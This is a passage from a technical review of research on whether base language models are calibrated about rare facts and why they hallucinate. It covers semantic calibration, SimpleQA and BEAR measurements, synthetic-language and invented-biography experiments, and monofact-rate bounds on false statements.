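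$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats per question.}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no change of this kind would lower its loss on them. They then assume that pretraining finds any such change that is easy to learn. They have only partial theoretical support for this assumption, but it is fairly weak because it doesn't require the best possible model, only that training hasn't missed an easy improvement.

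A language model writes one token at a time, which complicates the adjustment. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the wording is determined. It therefore has to estimate in advance how likely it is to end up at its leading answer. The researchers show that if a model has this estimate at every point in the answer, a small extra circuit can make the adjustment. The model can make this estimate without having the right answer, because it only has to predict its own output.

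This should be easy for a model when it recalls a fact and hard when it has to work through a mathematics problem. Base models did lose their calibration and become underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on the mathematics sets. On the easier set, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the models could learn to do this well. However, most of the poor results came from written reasoning, so the test mainly repeats the comparison between reasoning and direct answers. It also used only grade-school mathematics, so it is unknown whether the same relationship holds across factual questions about both famous and obscure people.

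### How much a small group affects the loss

Pretraining minimizes the average loss over all the training text, whereas the theorem requires that no easy improvement remains on the test questions themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this difference and assume that the condition holds on each evaluation set separately, which they consider plausible if the set corresponds to a reasonably large part of the training text.

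Correcting the model's confidence on a small group of questions does little to lower its average loss. Suppose one question in a thousand is of the kind above, where the model has confidence 0.70 and is right 40% of the time. Correcting its confidence would lower the loss on those questions by 0.19 nats each, but the average loss across all questions by only about 0.0002 nats. The benefit would be even smaller on real training text, which consists mostly of tokens that do not answer a factual question.

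An inequality in the appendix of the same study makes this more general. Correcting a confidence that is wrong by $\delta$ saves at least $2\delta^2$ nats per question. If the affected questions are a fraction $f$ of the total, the average saving is at least $2f\delta^2$. A model that has missed at most $\varepsilon$ of possible improvement can therefore have an error in that group no larger than

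$$\delta \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2f}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a model that has missed at most 0.0002 nats, which is again an illustrative figure.

| Group's share of all questions | Largest possible calibration error |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32 |

So a large error about a small group may have little effect on the training loss.

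Base models are not necessarily miscalibrated on rare facts, partly because such facts are common in aggregate. Each obscure person appears in only a few documents, but there are so many obscure people that a general rule, such as spreading probability more widely after an unfamiliar name, would apply to a large part of the training text. Learning such a rule could noticeably lower the average loss.

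Such a rule requires the model to recognize when it applies. In a technical remark, Nakkiran and colleagues extend their argument to several sets of questions at once, and conclude that a model will be calibrated on each set if it can predict its own answers and tell which set a question belongs to. Models do seem to have some information about how famous an entity is. Abdallah and colleagues measured the average log-probability that each of their 22 models gave to the tokens of an entity's name, without a surrounding question. The rank correlation with Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70, and it rose from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. Some of this correlation may come from names made up of common words.

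The other reason is that models learn many individual facts whose effect on the average loss is far below 0.0002 nats, so a small average benefit evidently does not prevent learning. But a model can learn a fact from a few sentences that state it, while learning how confident to be on a group of questions requires a pattern that holds across many facts.

If the mechanism is right, base models should be best calibrated on broad kinds of rare knowledge that they can recognize. There is less reason to expect good calibration on small groups that look like something more familiar, such as obscure people with famous namesakes.

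### What SimpleQA can show

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI collected the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, got 38% of the final set right, and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 9%.

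The questions are therefore hard for models, but nobody selected them by how often the facts appear in training text. One is about the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold in the US. Few documents are likely to mention that date, even though Underwood is famous. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and Wei and colleagues required each answer to have sources from at least two websites. SimpleQA probably contains few of the rarest facts, which may be recorded on only one web page.

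Choosing questions that models fail makes good calibration harder to achieve. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and researchers keep only the questions on which at least one of its four sampled answers is wrong. Among questions with confidence 0.95, they would keep nearly all of those where the leading answer is wrong but only 19% of those where it is right. Accuracy on the kept questions would be 78%, so the model would look overconfident by 17 points. The base models in the semantic calibration study were not used to choose the questions, so the effect on them should be weaker, but it will be present to the extent that they miss the same questions as GPT-4.

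Using only 50 samples also makes models look overconfident. If a model considers 20 dates equally likely, its true confidence in each is 0.05, but by chance one of them will typically turn up about six times in 50, giving a measured confidence of about 0.12. Errors in the reference answers, which Wei and colleagues estimate at around 3%, also make models look slightly overconfident. These biases make low calibration error on SimpleQA more impressive.

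Comparing TriviaQA with SimpleQA also roughly tests conditional calibration. If base models failed to lower their confidence enough on obscure questions, they should have been clearly more overconfident on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. They were not, which is some evidence against a large, general overconfidence about little-known facts.

This evidence is weaker because every prompt began with five solved questions from the same set. A model can infer a good deal about how hard the next question will be from five obscure ones. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about an obscure person provides no such clue. Drawing the five examples from a mix of easy and hard sets would show whether base models can judge difficulty from the question alone.

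Calibration errors could also cancel out in an average over SimpleQA. About a third of its answers are dates and a quarter are people. A base model might be underconfident on dates because its samples are spread over too many of them, and overconfident on people because its samples repeat well-known names too often. Measuring calibration separately by answer type and by the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject would be a straightforward check.

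Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to test the calibration of four post-trained OpenAI models. The models, including o1-preview, consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. When the researchers instead asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence, o1-preview was roughly calibrated.

### A probing study that found overconfidence

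The choice of measure may also explain why *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) found that most of the pretrained models it tested were overconfident. The first version, from January 2026, covered ten models trained to predict the next token and six trained to fill in hidden words, none of them listed as instruction-tuned.

They used BEAR, a test of 7,731 facts from 60 relations, such as where a person died or who wrote a book. Each fact comes with a list of possible answers, which averages 6.5 options in most relations and has 60 in the others. The test turns each option into a statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran", and the model's answer is the statement it gives the highest probability. Its confidence is that statement's probability divided by the total probability of all the options, as in other multiple-choice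 tests.

Kissling and colleagues measured error with a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. The table shows some of the next-token models.

| Model | Accuracy | Error, one wording | Error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | 0.113 | 0.032 |
| OPT 6.7B | 43% | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| OPT 1.3B | 31% | 0.207 | 0.056 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25% | 0.240 | 0.068 |
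| GPT-2 | 13% | 0.295 | 0.100 |

Dividing by the total for the listed options can make an unsure model look confident. Suppose that after "Balach Marri died in", a model gives Afghanistan a probability of 0.08 and Iran 0.02, and spreads the other 0.90 over unlisted cities, years and countries. If any other listed options have negligible probability, its confidence in Afghanistan becomes 0.80, although it would name Afghanistan in only about four of 50 free answers. A model that is calibrated over everything it might write can therefore be miscalibrated when researchers count only the listed options.

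In a later version of the study, Kissling and colleagues also varied the number of answer options and found that small next-token models were better calibrated when there were more of them. OPT 6.7B had a calibration error of 0.154 on BEAR but 0.323 on FACTOR, a different test with four options per question. When the researchers cut the BEAR questions to five options, models of similar accuracy had nearly the same error as on FACTOR. Much of the overconfidence therefore depends on the format of the test.

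A second difference is that the basic BEAR score uses only one wording of each fact. The last column of the table shows the results when Kissling and colleagues used five. They took the model's least confident answer across the five wordings, then averaged its confidence in that answer over all five, counting zero wherever it chose a different one. Suppose the model answers Afghanistan under three wordings, with confidence 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and Iran under the other two, with confidence 0.60 and 0.50. The method selects Iran, with a confidence of (0.60 + 0.50)/5 = 0.22.

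This rule nearly always lowers confidence, which would help any overconfident model. But the models' answers did change with the wording, which a score based on one wording cannot reflect. Counting how many of the five wordings produced the same answer, without using the probabilities, gives a very coarse score and worked much worse.

GPT-2 and OPT are also much older than the models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. On BEAR, the more accurate models were better calibrated, whereas semantic calibration was unrelated to accuracy. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in calibration, since newer base models with about half a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered freely. Running the 50-sample test on GPT-2 and OPT, or BEAR on the Qwen and Llama base models, would separate the effect of the models from that of the measure.

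The 50-sample result is more relevant than the BEAR result to questions that a model answers in its own words. The BEAR result applies when a system uses a base model to choose from a fixed list, for example to fill a gap in a database. Overconfidence is a problem in that setting, and it was worst for the models that had learned the fewest facts. Neither study compared common facts with rare ones.

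### The missing comparison by training frequency

Searches of arXiv found no study that compares a base model's confidence with its accuracy on facts that appear at different frequencies in ordinary training text, though one may exist elsewhere.

The closest study is *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* by Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025). They used RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but don't state whether these were the base or instruction-tuned versions. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama training text and counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer appeared in it. They then used these counts and each answer's average log-probability to train small classifiers to predict whether the answer was right.

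If a model's confidence already reflects everything that frequency predicts about accuracy, adding frequency counts should not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The counts barely helped on TriviaQA. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a small neural network classified 77.6% correctly from the log-probability alone and 78.1% with the counts and the question's log-probability added. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the accuracy of a shallow decision tree rose from 59% to 73%. But a single cutoff on the log-probability reached 64%, and its accuracy varied widely between runs.

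Zhang and colleagues found that the counts were good at identifying cases where the models wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, so the counts may also have helped on NQ-Open for a reason unrelated to rare facts. Counts of token sequences also don't measure the rarity of a fact very well. In NQ-Open, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions never appear in the training text, and many of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him".

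The TriviaQA result weakly suggests that log-probability already captures most of what these counts can predict but, like AUROC, it does not measure calibration. The researchers had the counts and log-probabilities for every answer but did not compare confidence with accuracy at different frequencies.

Other studies provide parts of what is needed. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) tested ways of estimating confidence on PopQA but left how popularity relates to confidence for future work. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted how many sentences in a training corpus mention both entities of each BEAR fact, then trained several models on that corpus. Applying Kissling and colleagues' confidence scores to those models would give confidence and accuracy at each frequency, although the scores would still depend on the list of answer options.

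Applying the 50-sample measure to BLOOM or GPT-Neo, with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, would avoid that dependence. About 400 questions in each frequency band would measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points. The solved examples in the prompt should come from all the bands, so they do not reveal whether the next question is about something rare.

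## Artificial languages and invented biographies with known frequencies

*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that even with full access to a model's training text, estimating how often a particular fact appears in it is hard. The true probability of a sentence is harder still to find, since nobody knows how likely English speakers are to write it. Some researchers therefore train models on text they generate themselves, which lets them set the frequencies or calculate the probabilities exactly.

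### A language model as the true language

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one language model to define an artificial language for other models to learn. They trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text, then sampled new sentences from it. The network's token probabilities give the exact probability of any sentence in this language.

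They then trained new models on 1 million of the sampled sentences. These were base models: GPT-2 networks of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of network. On 500,000 further sentences, the researchers compared each model's probability, $p_M$, with the true one, $p_L$. They defined the error on a sentence $x$ as

$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x).$$

An error of −2 means that the model gave the sentence about 14% of its true probability.

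The models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. They did not give common sentences too much. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, each swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token. The model they tested, a medium-sized GPT-2, gave heavily edited sentences too much probability. It also overestimated the probability of most random strings of tokens.

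More training data reduced the underestimation without removing it. The researchers trained three models on 30 million sentences, with a fresh sample of 500,000 in each round. The medium-sized GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.6 on new sentences, compared with 25.4 for the version trained on 1 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. The errors shrank quickly at first and then leveled off below zero.

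Thirty million sentences is probably less than a billion tokens, while OLMo 2's pretraining text has four trillion. The errors might have kept falling with far more data, a larger network or a different training schedule. But the GPT-2 models had the same design as the network that produced the language, so the language should have been unusually easy for them to learn.

### What the underestimation means

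Average underestimation is guaranteed for any imperfect model. If the test sentences come from the true language, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_L}\bigl[\ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x)\bigr] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_M) \le 0.$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose a language has two sentences, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The average error in log probability is 0.9 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.2/0.1), or about −0.04, which is negative even though the model gives the rare sentence twice its true probability.

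The growth of the error with rarity is the more informative result, because the formula does not require it. The models may have given rare sentences too little probability as a group. Or their estimates for rare sentences may have been more erratic, which would also make the average error more negative, because an underestimate changes the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate does. For example, if a model gives one sentence 1.9 times its true probability and an equally likely sentence 0.1 times, their combined probability is correct, but the average error is −0.83.

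The damaged sentences help here because no theorem requires a model to overestimate their probability. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so any excess probability on malformed text must come from well-formed text. But LeBrun and colleagues measured the typical error on damaged sentences, not the total probability of all malformed text. Sampling sentences from the new model and scoring them with the original network would give a better estimate of how much probability had moved to malformed text.

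Rare sentences are also usually long, and small errors on each token add up. To check whether this explained the pattern, the researchers multiplied the average error per token by sentence length. The errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so length explains at most part of the pattern.

A sentence can be rare without stating a rare fact. In the artificial language, "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" about 1 in $10^{18}$. Neither is about an obscure person or place. The language is a network's imitation of web text, so there are no facts for a model to get right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows how well models reproduce the probabilities of text, which is what pretraining rewards, but it does not compare their confidence with their accuracy.

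LeBrun and colleagues found larger errors when they made the artificial language more predictable. Statements of fact are predictable because only one birthplace can correctly follow a person's name. This suggests the underestimation could be worse for facts, though the researchers changed the predictability of the whole language rather than of particular statements.

### Biographies of invented people

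Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented people, gave each one attributes such as a birth date and a birthplace, and wrote their biographies from templates, with sentences like "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, so predicting the word "Shanghai" amounts to answering a question about where he was born.

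Zucchet and colleagues trained small base models, by default transformers with eight layers and 44 million parameters outside the embeddings. For each person, they kept some templates out of training and used them for testing, so a model could do well only if it had learned the facts rather than the wording of particular sentences.

The models first learned how common each attribute value was among all the people. Their performance then plateaued for a long time before they began to connect individual people with their attributes. According to the researchers' fitted curve, the plateau for 64,000 people ends at about step 3,400 of 16,000 training steps. Doubling the number of people makes the plateau about 75% longer.

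During this level stretch, the models were developing the attention patterns that let them use a name to look up a fact. Attention patterns control how information passes between tokens. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had finished this phase, the level stretch disappeared.

The level at which performance stalls is the no-knowledge baseline. It is the best that a model can do if it has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. Its average loss is the entropy of the attribute values,

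$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of people with value $a$.

Suppose 30% of the invented people were born in Shanghai and 1% in each of 70 other cities. The baseline gives Shanghai a probability of 0.30 and every other city 0.01, whatever the person's name, and its loss is 3.58 nats. This is also the calibrated response for a person who was not in the training text. The invented name gives no clue to the birthplace, so "Shanghai" will be right 30% of the time, which matches its probability of 0.30.

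### Confidence about people outside the training text

The models stopped giving this response soon after they began to learn about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues tested them on 16,000 people left out of training. Shortly after the plateau ended, the loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline, and the models began to give wrong attribute values with high confidence.

The Shanghai example shows how this can happen. Suppose an unfamiliar name resembles names in the training text, and the model gives 0.80 to the city this resemblance suggests. It divides the other 0.20 among all the cities according to how common they are. Suppose also that such resemblances suggest each city as often as it occurs among the people in the training text.

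| Response to an unfamiliar name | Average confidence | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-knowledge baseline | 0.30 | 30% | 3.58 |
| 0.80 on a city suggested by the name | 0.82 | 10% | 4.91 |

A loss above the baseline can come from overconfidence or from spreading probability too evenly, so Zucchet and colleagues also recorded the probability of the most likely token. For people outside the training text, expected accuracy should not exceed the share of the most common value, so confidence above that share is overconfidence. However, their measure averages over all the tokens of a value, which can make confidence in the whole value look too high, as in Ni and colleagues' study.

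The models were less confident about people who were not in the training text than about those who were, so their probabilities contained some information about which names were familiar. The researchers suggested that storing more people might crowd the names together inside the network and make unfamiliar ones harder to tell apart. But increasing the number of people made little difference to the confidence measures.

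The training text may be partly responsible for the overconfidence. Once everyone in it has appeared several times, no unfamiliar names remain, so confident guesses about unfamiliar people do not raise the training loss. Ordinary web text keeps introducing new names, so the pressure against miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues describe still applies there. Base models trained on web text may well handle unfamiliar names better than these small models did.

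### False claims in the training data

Limited memory can also make a model highly confident in false claims, even when training penalizes that confidence. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a model that has to give high scores to a set of true claims and low scores to all others. The true claims are random, so no general rule can identify them, and they make up a tiny fraction of all possible claims.

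Guo and Li proved that a model with limited memory does best by giving the same high score to all true claims and some false ones, and zero to the rest. If the model stores $b$ bits for each true claim, the share of false claims with the high score is $2^{-b}$, which is a quarter when $b = 2$.

Such a model can still be calibrated on average. If training gives equal weight to true and false claims, the best high score with 2 bits per claim works out to 0.80. In a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, 80% of the claims with this score are true. If nine tenths of the test claims are false, however, only 31% of the claims with this score are true, so the same model is overconfident about them by 49 percentage points.

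Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some strings outside the set as high as those inside it, roughly as the theory predicts. The results were similar when Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 book identification numbers. Because these models judged whether a string belonged to a set rather than predicting text, the experiments do not directly show how a base model answers questions.

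*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derived the same limit in another way and showed that general rules compete with individual facts for a model's memory, though this competition is weaker in larger models. A model with billions of parameters could therefore have relatively little memory available for obscure facts, since rules help it predict far more of its training text.

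*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests post-trained chat models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities that should be unfamiliar to them. Jung and Gonen made the names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those with no exact match in the Dolma corpus, so the known frequency was zero. When asked what a concept meant, six models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters answered as if it existed 33% of the time. When asked directly whether it existed, they failed to reject or question it 16% of the time.

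The rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 to 73% for Gemma 3. Part of this difference is general caution, since the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Jung and Gonen measured whether the models answered, not how confident they were.

### Common and rare people

In most of these experiments, all the invented people appeared equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also tried uneven frequencies, in which the person ranked $k$ appeared with frequency proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, everyone is equally common, and with $\alpha = 1$, the most common person appears ten times as often as the tenth most common.

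Moderately uneven frequencies shortened the level stretch, which was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The model sees the most frequent people often enough to learn quickly how to look up facts by name, and it can then use the same mechanism for everyone else. But it still needs to see each rare person several times, so very uneven frequencies slow the rest of the learning. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that large language models may learn to recall facts sooner because frequencies in internet text are so uneven.

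In one experiment, the researchers made 8,000 of 128,000 people "celebrities" with eight times the weight of the others. After 16,000 steps, the model recalled facts about the celebrities correctly and with high confidence, but its accuracy on the other 120,000 people was about 50%. Further training on those 120,000 raised it to nearly 70%. Because the two groups' biographies differed only in frequency, this is cleaner evidence that frequency matters than a comparison of real trivia questions, which also differ in difficulty.

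The experiment does not show whether the model was overconfident about rare people, because it compared the model's confidence on people inside and outside the training text, not on celebrities and everyone else. Measuring confidence for people at each frequency would provide that comparison, which is missing for real text. Other experiments come closer by varying the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

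Frequency can also affect a model's answers before it has learned the relevant facts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models learned to compare people's birth years. When the synthetic training data mentioned some people far more often than others, frequency strongly influenced the models' answers for about 1,000 steps early in training. This influence was weaker when the data mentioned everyone equally often. Uneven frequencies in training text may therefore be one source of the preference for common answers that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

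### Too little probability for the truth, too much for the answer

LeBrun and colleagues found that models gave rare sentences too little probability, while Zucchet and colleagues found that models were too confident about unfamiliar people. These results are compatible because the error on a rare sentence depends on the probability the model gives to the actual text, whereas calibration depends on the probability it gives to its own answer, which may be different.

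Suppose a person missing from the training text was born in Porto, one of the 70 less common cities in the example. Any biography of her would name Porto, so the true probability of Porto after "She was born in" is close to 1. The no-knowledge baseline is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives Porto 0.01, which is 100 times too low. If her name suggests another city, the overconfident model gives Porto 0.002, which is 500 times too low, and gives the wrong city at least 0.80.

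A model can also be underconfident, giving the correct answer too little probability. If it gives Porto 0.40 and no other city more than 0.05, its answer is correct, but Porto has less than half the probability it should. If 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.40 are right, it is underconfident by 50 percentage points.

The effect on confidence depends on where the missing probability goes. In the artificial language, at least some of it seems to have gone to a huge number of malformed strings, each with a tiny probability. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models tend to spread probability too evenly, which would lower confidence in the leading answer to a factual question. In the invented biographies, much of the probability went to a single wrong value. The biographies probably better predict how a model will respond to factual questions, because the answers usually come from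 a short list of plausible names or dates.

Sampling can also turn spread-out probability into overconfidence. Many systems discard unlikely tokens as they generate text and divide the probability among the rest. Top-k sampling, a common method, keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes such methods as attempts to recover a conservative estimate of the true distribution. They remove much of the malformed text.

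They can also remove rare truths. If each city in the example is a single token, top-k sampling with $k = 10$ leaves the no-knowledge baseline with Shanghai and nine other cities, probably not including Porto. Shanghai's share of the samples rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.39, or 0.77, while its accuracy stays at 30%. A researcher who measured confidence by how often the samples agreed would find the model overconfident by 47 percentage points, even though its original probabilities were calibrated.

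## Facts that appear only once in training

Counting the facts that appear only once in a training text gives an estimate of how often new text will contain facts that the training text lacks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to prove that a calibrated base model must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if everything in its training text is true. Because the theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, it does not show that base models are overconfident about rare facts.

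### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 are of species she saw exactly once. By Good-Turing estimation, the chance that her next sighting is of a species she hasn't recorded yet is about 50/1,000, or 5%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Shuffling the 1,000 sightings shows why the method works. The last sighting is the first of its species exactly when that species appears only once in the list. Every sighting is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is 5%. The chance of a new species after 999 sightings is almost the same as after 1,000. The method works however common or rare the species are, as long as each sighting is an independent draw from the same population.

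The monofact rate is the share of fact mentions in a training text that are of facts appearing only once. If 20,000 of 100,000 mentions are of such facts, about 20% of the fact mentions in further text from the same source will be of facts that the training text didn't contain.

The monofact rate is a share of mentions, not of distinct facts, and the two can differ a lot. If a text gives 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's birthdays ten times each, a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, but the monofact rate is 20/820, or 2.4%.

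### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. They argue that if the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of the facts in new text will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Nearly all the plausible unseen statements are false, and nothing in the training text shows which ones are true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

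The full theorem subtracts three terms from the monofact rate $\widehat{MF}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{share of false statements} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number of true statements is at most $e^{-s}$ times the number of plausible false ones. The model's miscalibration, $\mathrm{Mis}$, is roughly the share of its probability that would have to move to make the model calibrated.

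Take 100,000 sampled facts, 20,000 of them seen once, with a miscalibration of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.01$. The last term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\ln 600}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.02.$$

If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the term before it is only 0.0003. Therefore, at least 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.02, or about 13%, of the factual claims the model generates are false.

This guarantee cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated algorithm whose rate of falsehoods is no higher than the monofact rate. It repeats facts from its training text most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration alone does not require a higher rate of falsehoods.

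### Facts that cannot be worked out

The most important assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them does not help in guessing the others. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what someone named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. A reader who has not seen the sentence cannot work out these details. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 follows from rules, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

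Formally, given the training text, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions that allow some differences. But the guarantee becomes useless if the facts are too predictable, for example if most people eat the same lunch every day.

In practice, many rare facts are partly predictable. Earlier tests of popularity found that a person's name often indicates their country, so a model can correctly state the nationality of someone it has never read about. The theorem therefore applies better to birthdays than to nationalities.

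The monofact rate also differs between types of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches appear only once, which would imply that about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches are false. Scholarly references usually appear several times, on authors' websites and in other papers' bibliographies, so the theorem cannot explain why models invent so many of them. One can apply the theorem to each type separately, but must then measure the miscalibration term for that type rather than over all types together.

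### Statements and answers

Calibration in this theorem compares how often the model writes a whole statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. Suppose a model writes each of four statements with probability 0.05, and their true frequencies are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. These frequencies average 0.05, so the model is calibrated on this group. The 0.05 is the probability that the model writes a given statement without being asked a question, not its confidence that the statement is true.

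A model can therefore generate many falsehoods and still have the right confidence in every answer. For example, when the no-knowledge baseline is asked for the birthday of a person missing from the training text, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365. Its answer is nearly always wrong, but its confidence of 0.3% matches its accuracy. A model that gave one date a probability of 80% would be overconfident. The small models trained on invented biographies were overconfident about unseen people, but the theorem doesn't imply that a base model will be.

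The error can look like overconfidence to the reader, because "She was born on 7 March" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 0.003 or 0.99. A researcher can detect the low-probability case by sampling 50 answers, which will include dozens of different dates.

Under the theorem, miscalibration can reduce falsehoods. A model that copies random sentences from an accurate training text never writes anything false. It assigns no probability to the 20% of facts missing from the text, so its miscalibration is about 0.20 and the lower bound on its rate of falsehoods falls to zero.

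Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the base model is well calibrated and the post-trained model is less so. These plots measure confidence in answers, so they do not test the kind of calibration used in the theorem. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that measuring the theorem's kind is computationally intractable for many models.

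### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the classifier does no better than chance on some kind of fact, nearly everything the model generates about such facts will be wrong.

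They then apply this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. The singleton rate $sr$ is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - d,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $d$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$, and compares their total probability under the model with their total under the training distribution.

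Pretraining should make $d$ small, because if $d$ were large, a simple rescaling of probabilities would lower the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make the same argument about confidence in answers, but theirs covers every confidence level, while $d$ involves only one threshold.

The new bound needs much more data than the original one. With 100,000 examples, the third term is 0.33, so a singleton rate of 20% doesn't guarantee any wrong responses. With 10 million examples, the term is 0.04, and the same singleton rate guarantees that at least 10% of responses are wrong if $d$ is 0.05. Pretraining datasets are far larger, so the requirement matters mainly for small experiments.

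Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model produces such answers about as often as they appear in the text. If nearly every mention of someone's birthday in the text includes a date, the model will nearly always produce a date too, including for people it has no information about.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining text, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This holds only if the 20% is a share of mentions. In the earlier example of 100 birthdays, the bound would be at most 2.4%.

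The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where this assumption fails. That will be true for people who look up their neighbours, but people who mostly ask about celebrities will see fewer errors.

After post-training, a system could avoid errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess can only help the score.

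They also tested four post-trained models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA with the scoring rule stated in each question. When the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, all four scored worse than a model that never answered, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They also scored worse than never answering when the threshold was 90%. This is evidence of overconfidence on hard factual questions, but it comes from post-trained models, and SimpleQA's selection of questions may exaggerate the effect.

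### Film credits and repeated biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models whose monofact rate they could control. The journal version appeared in February 2026.

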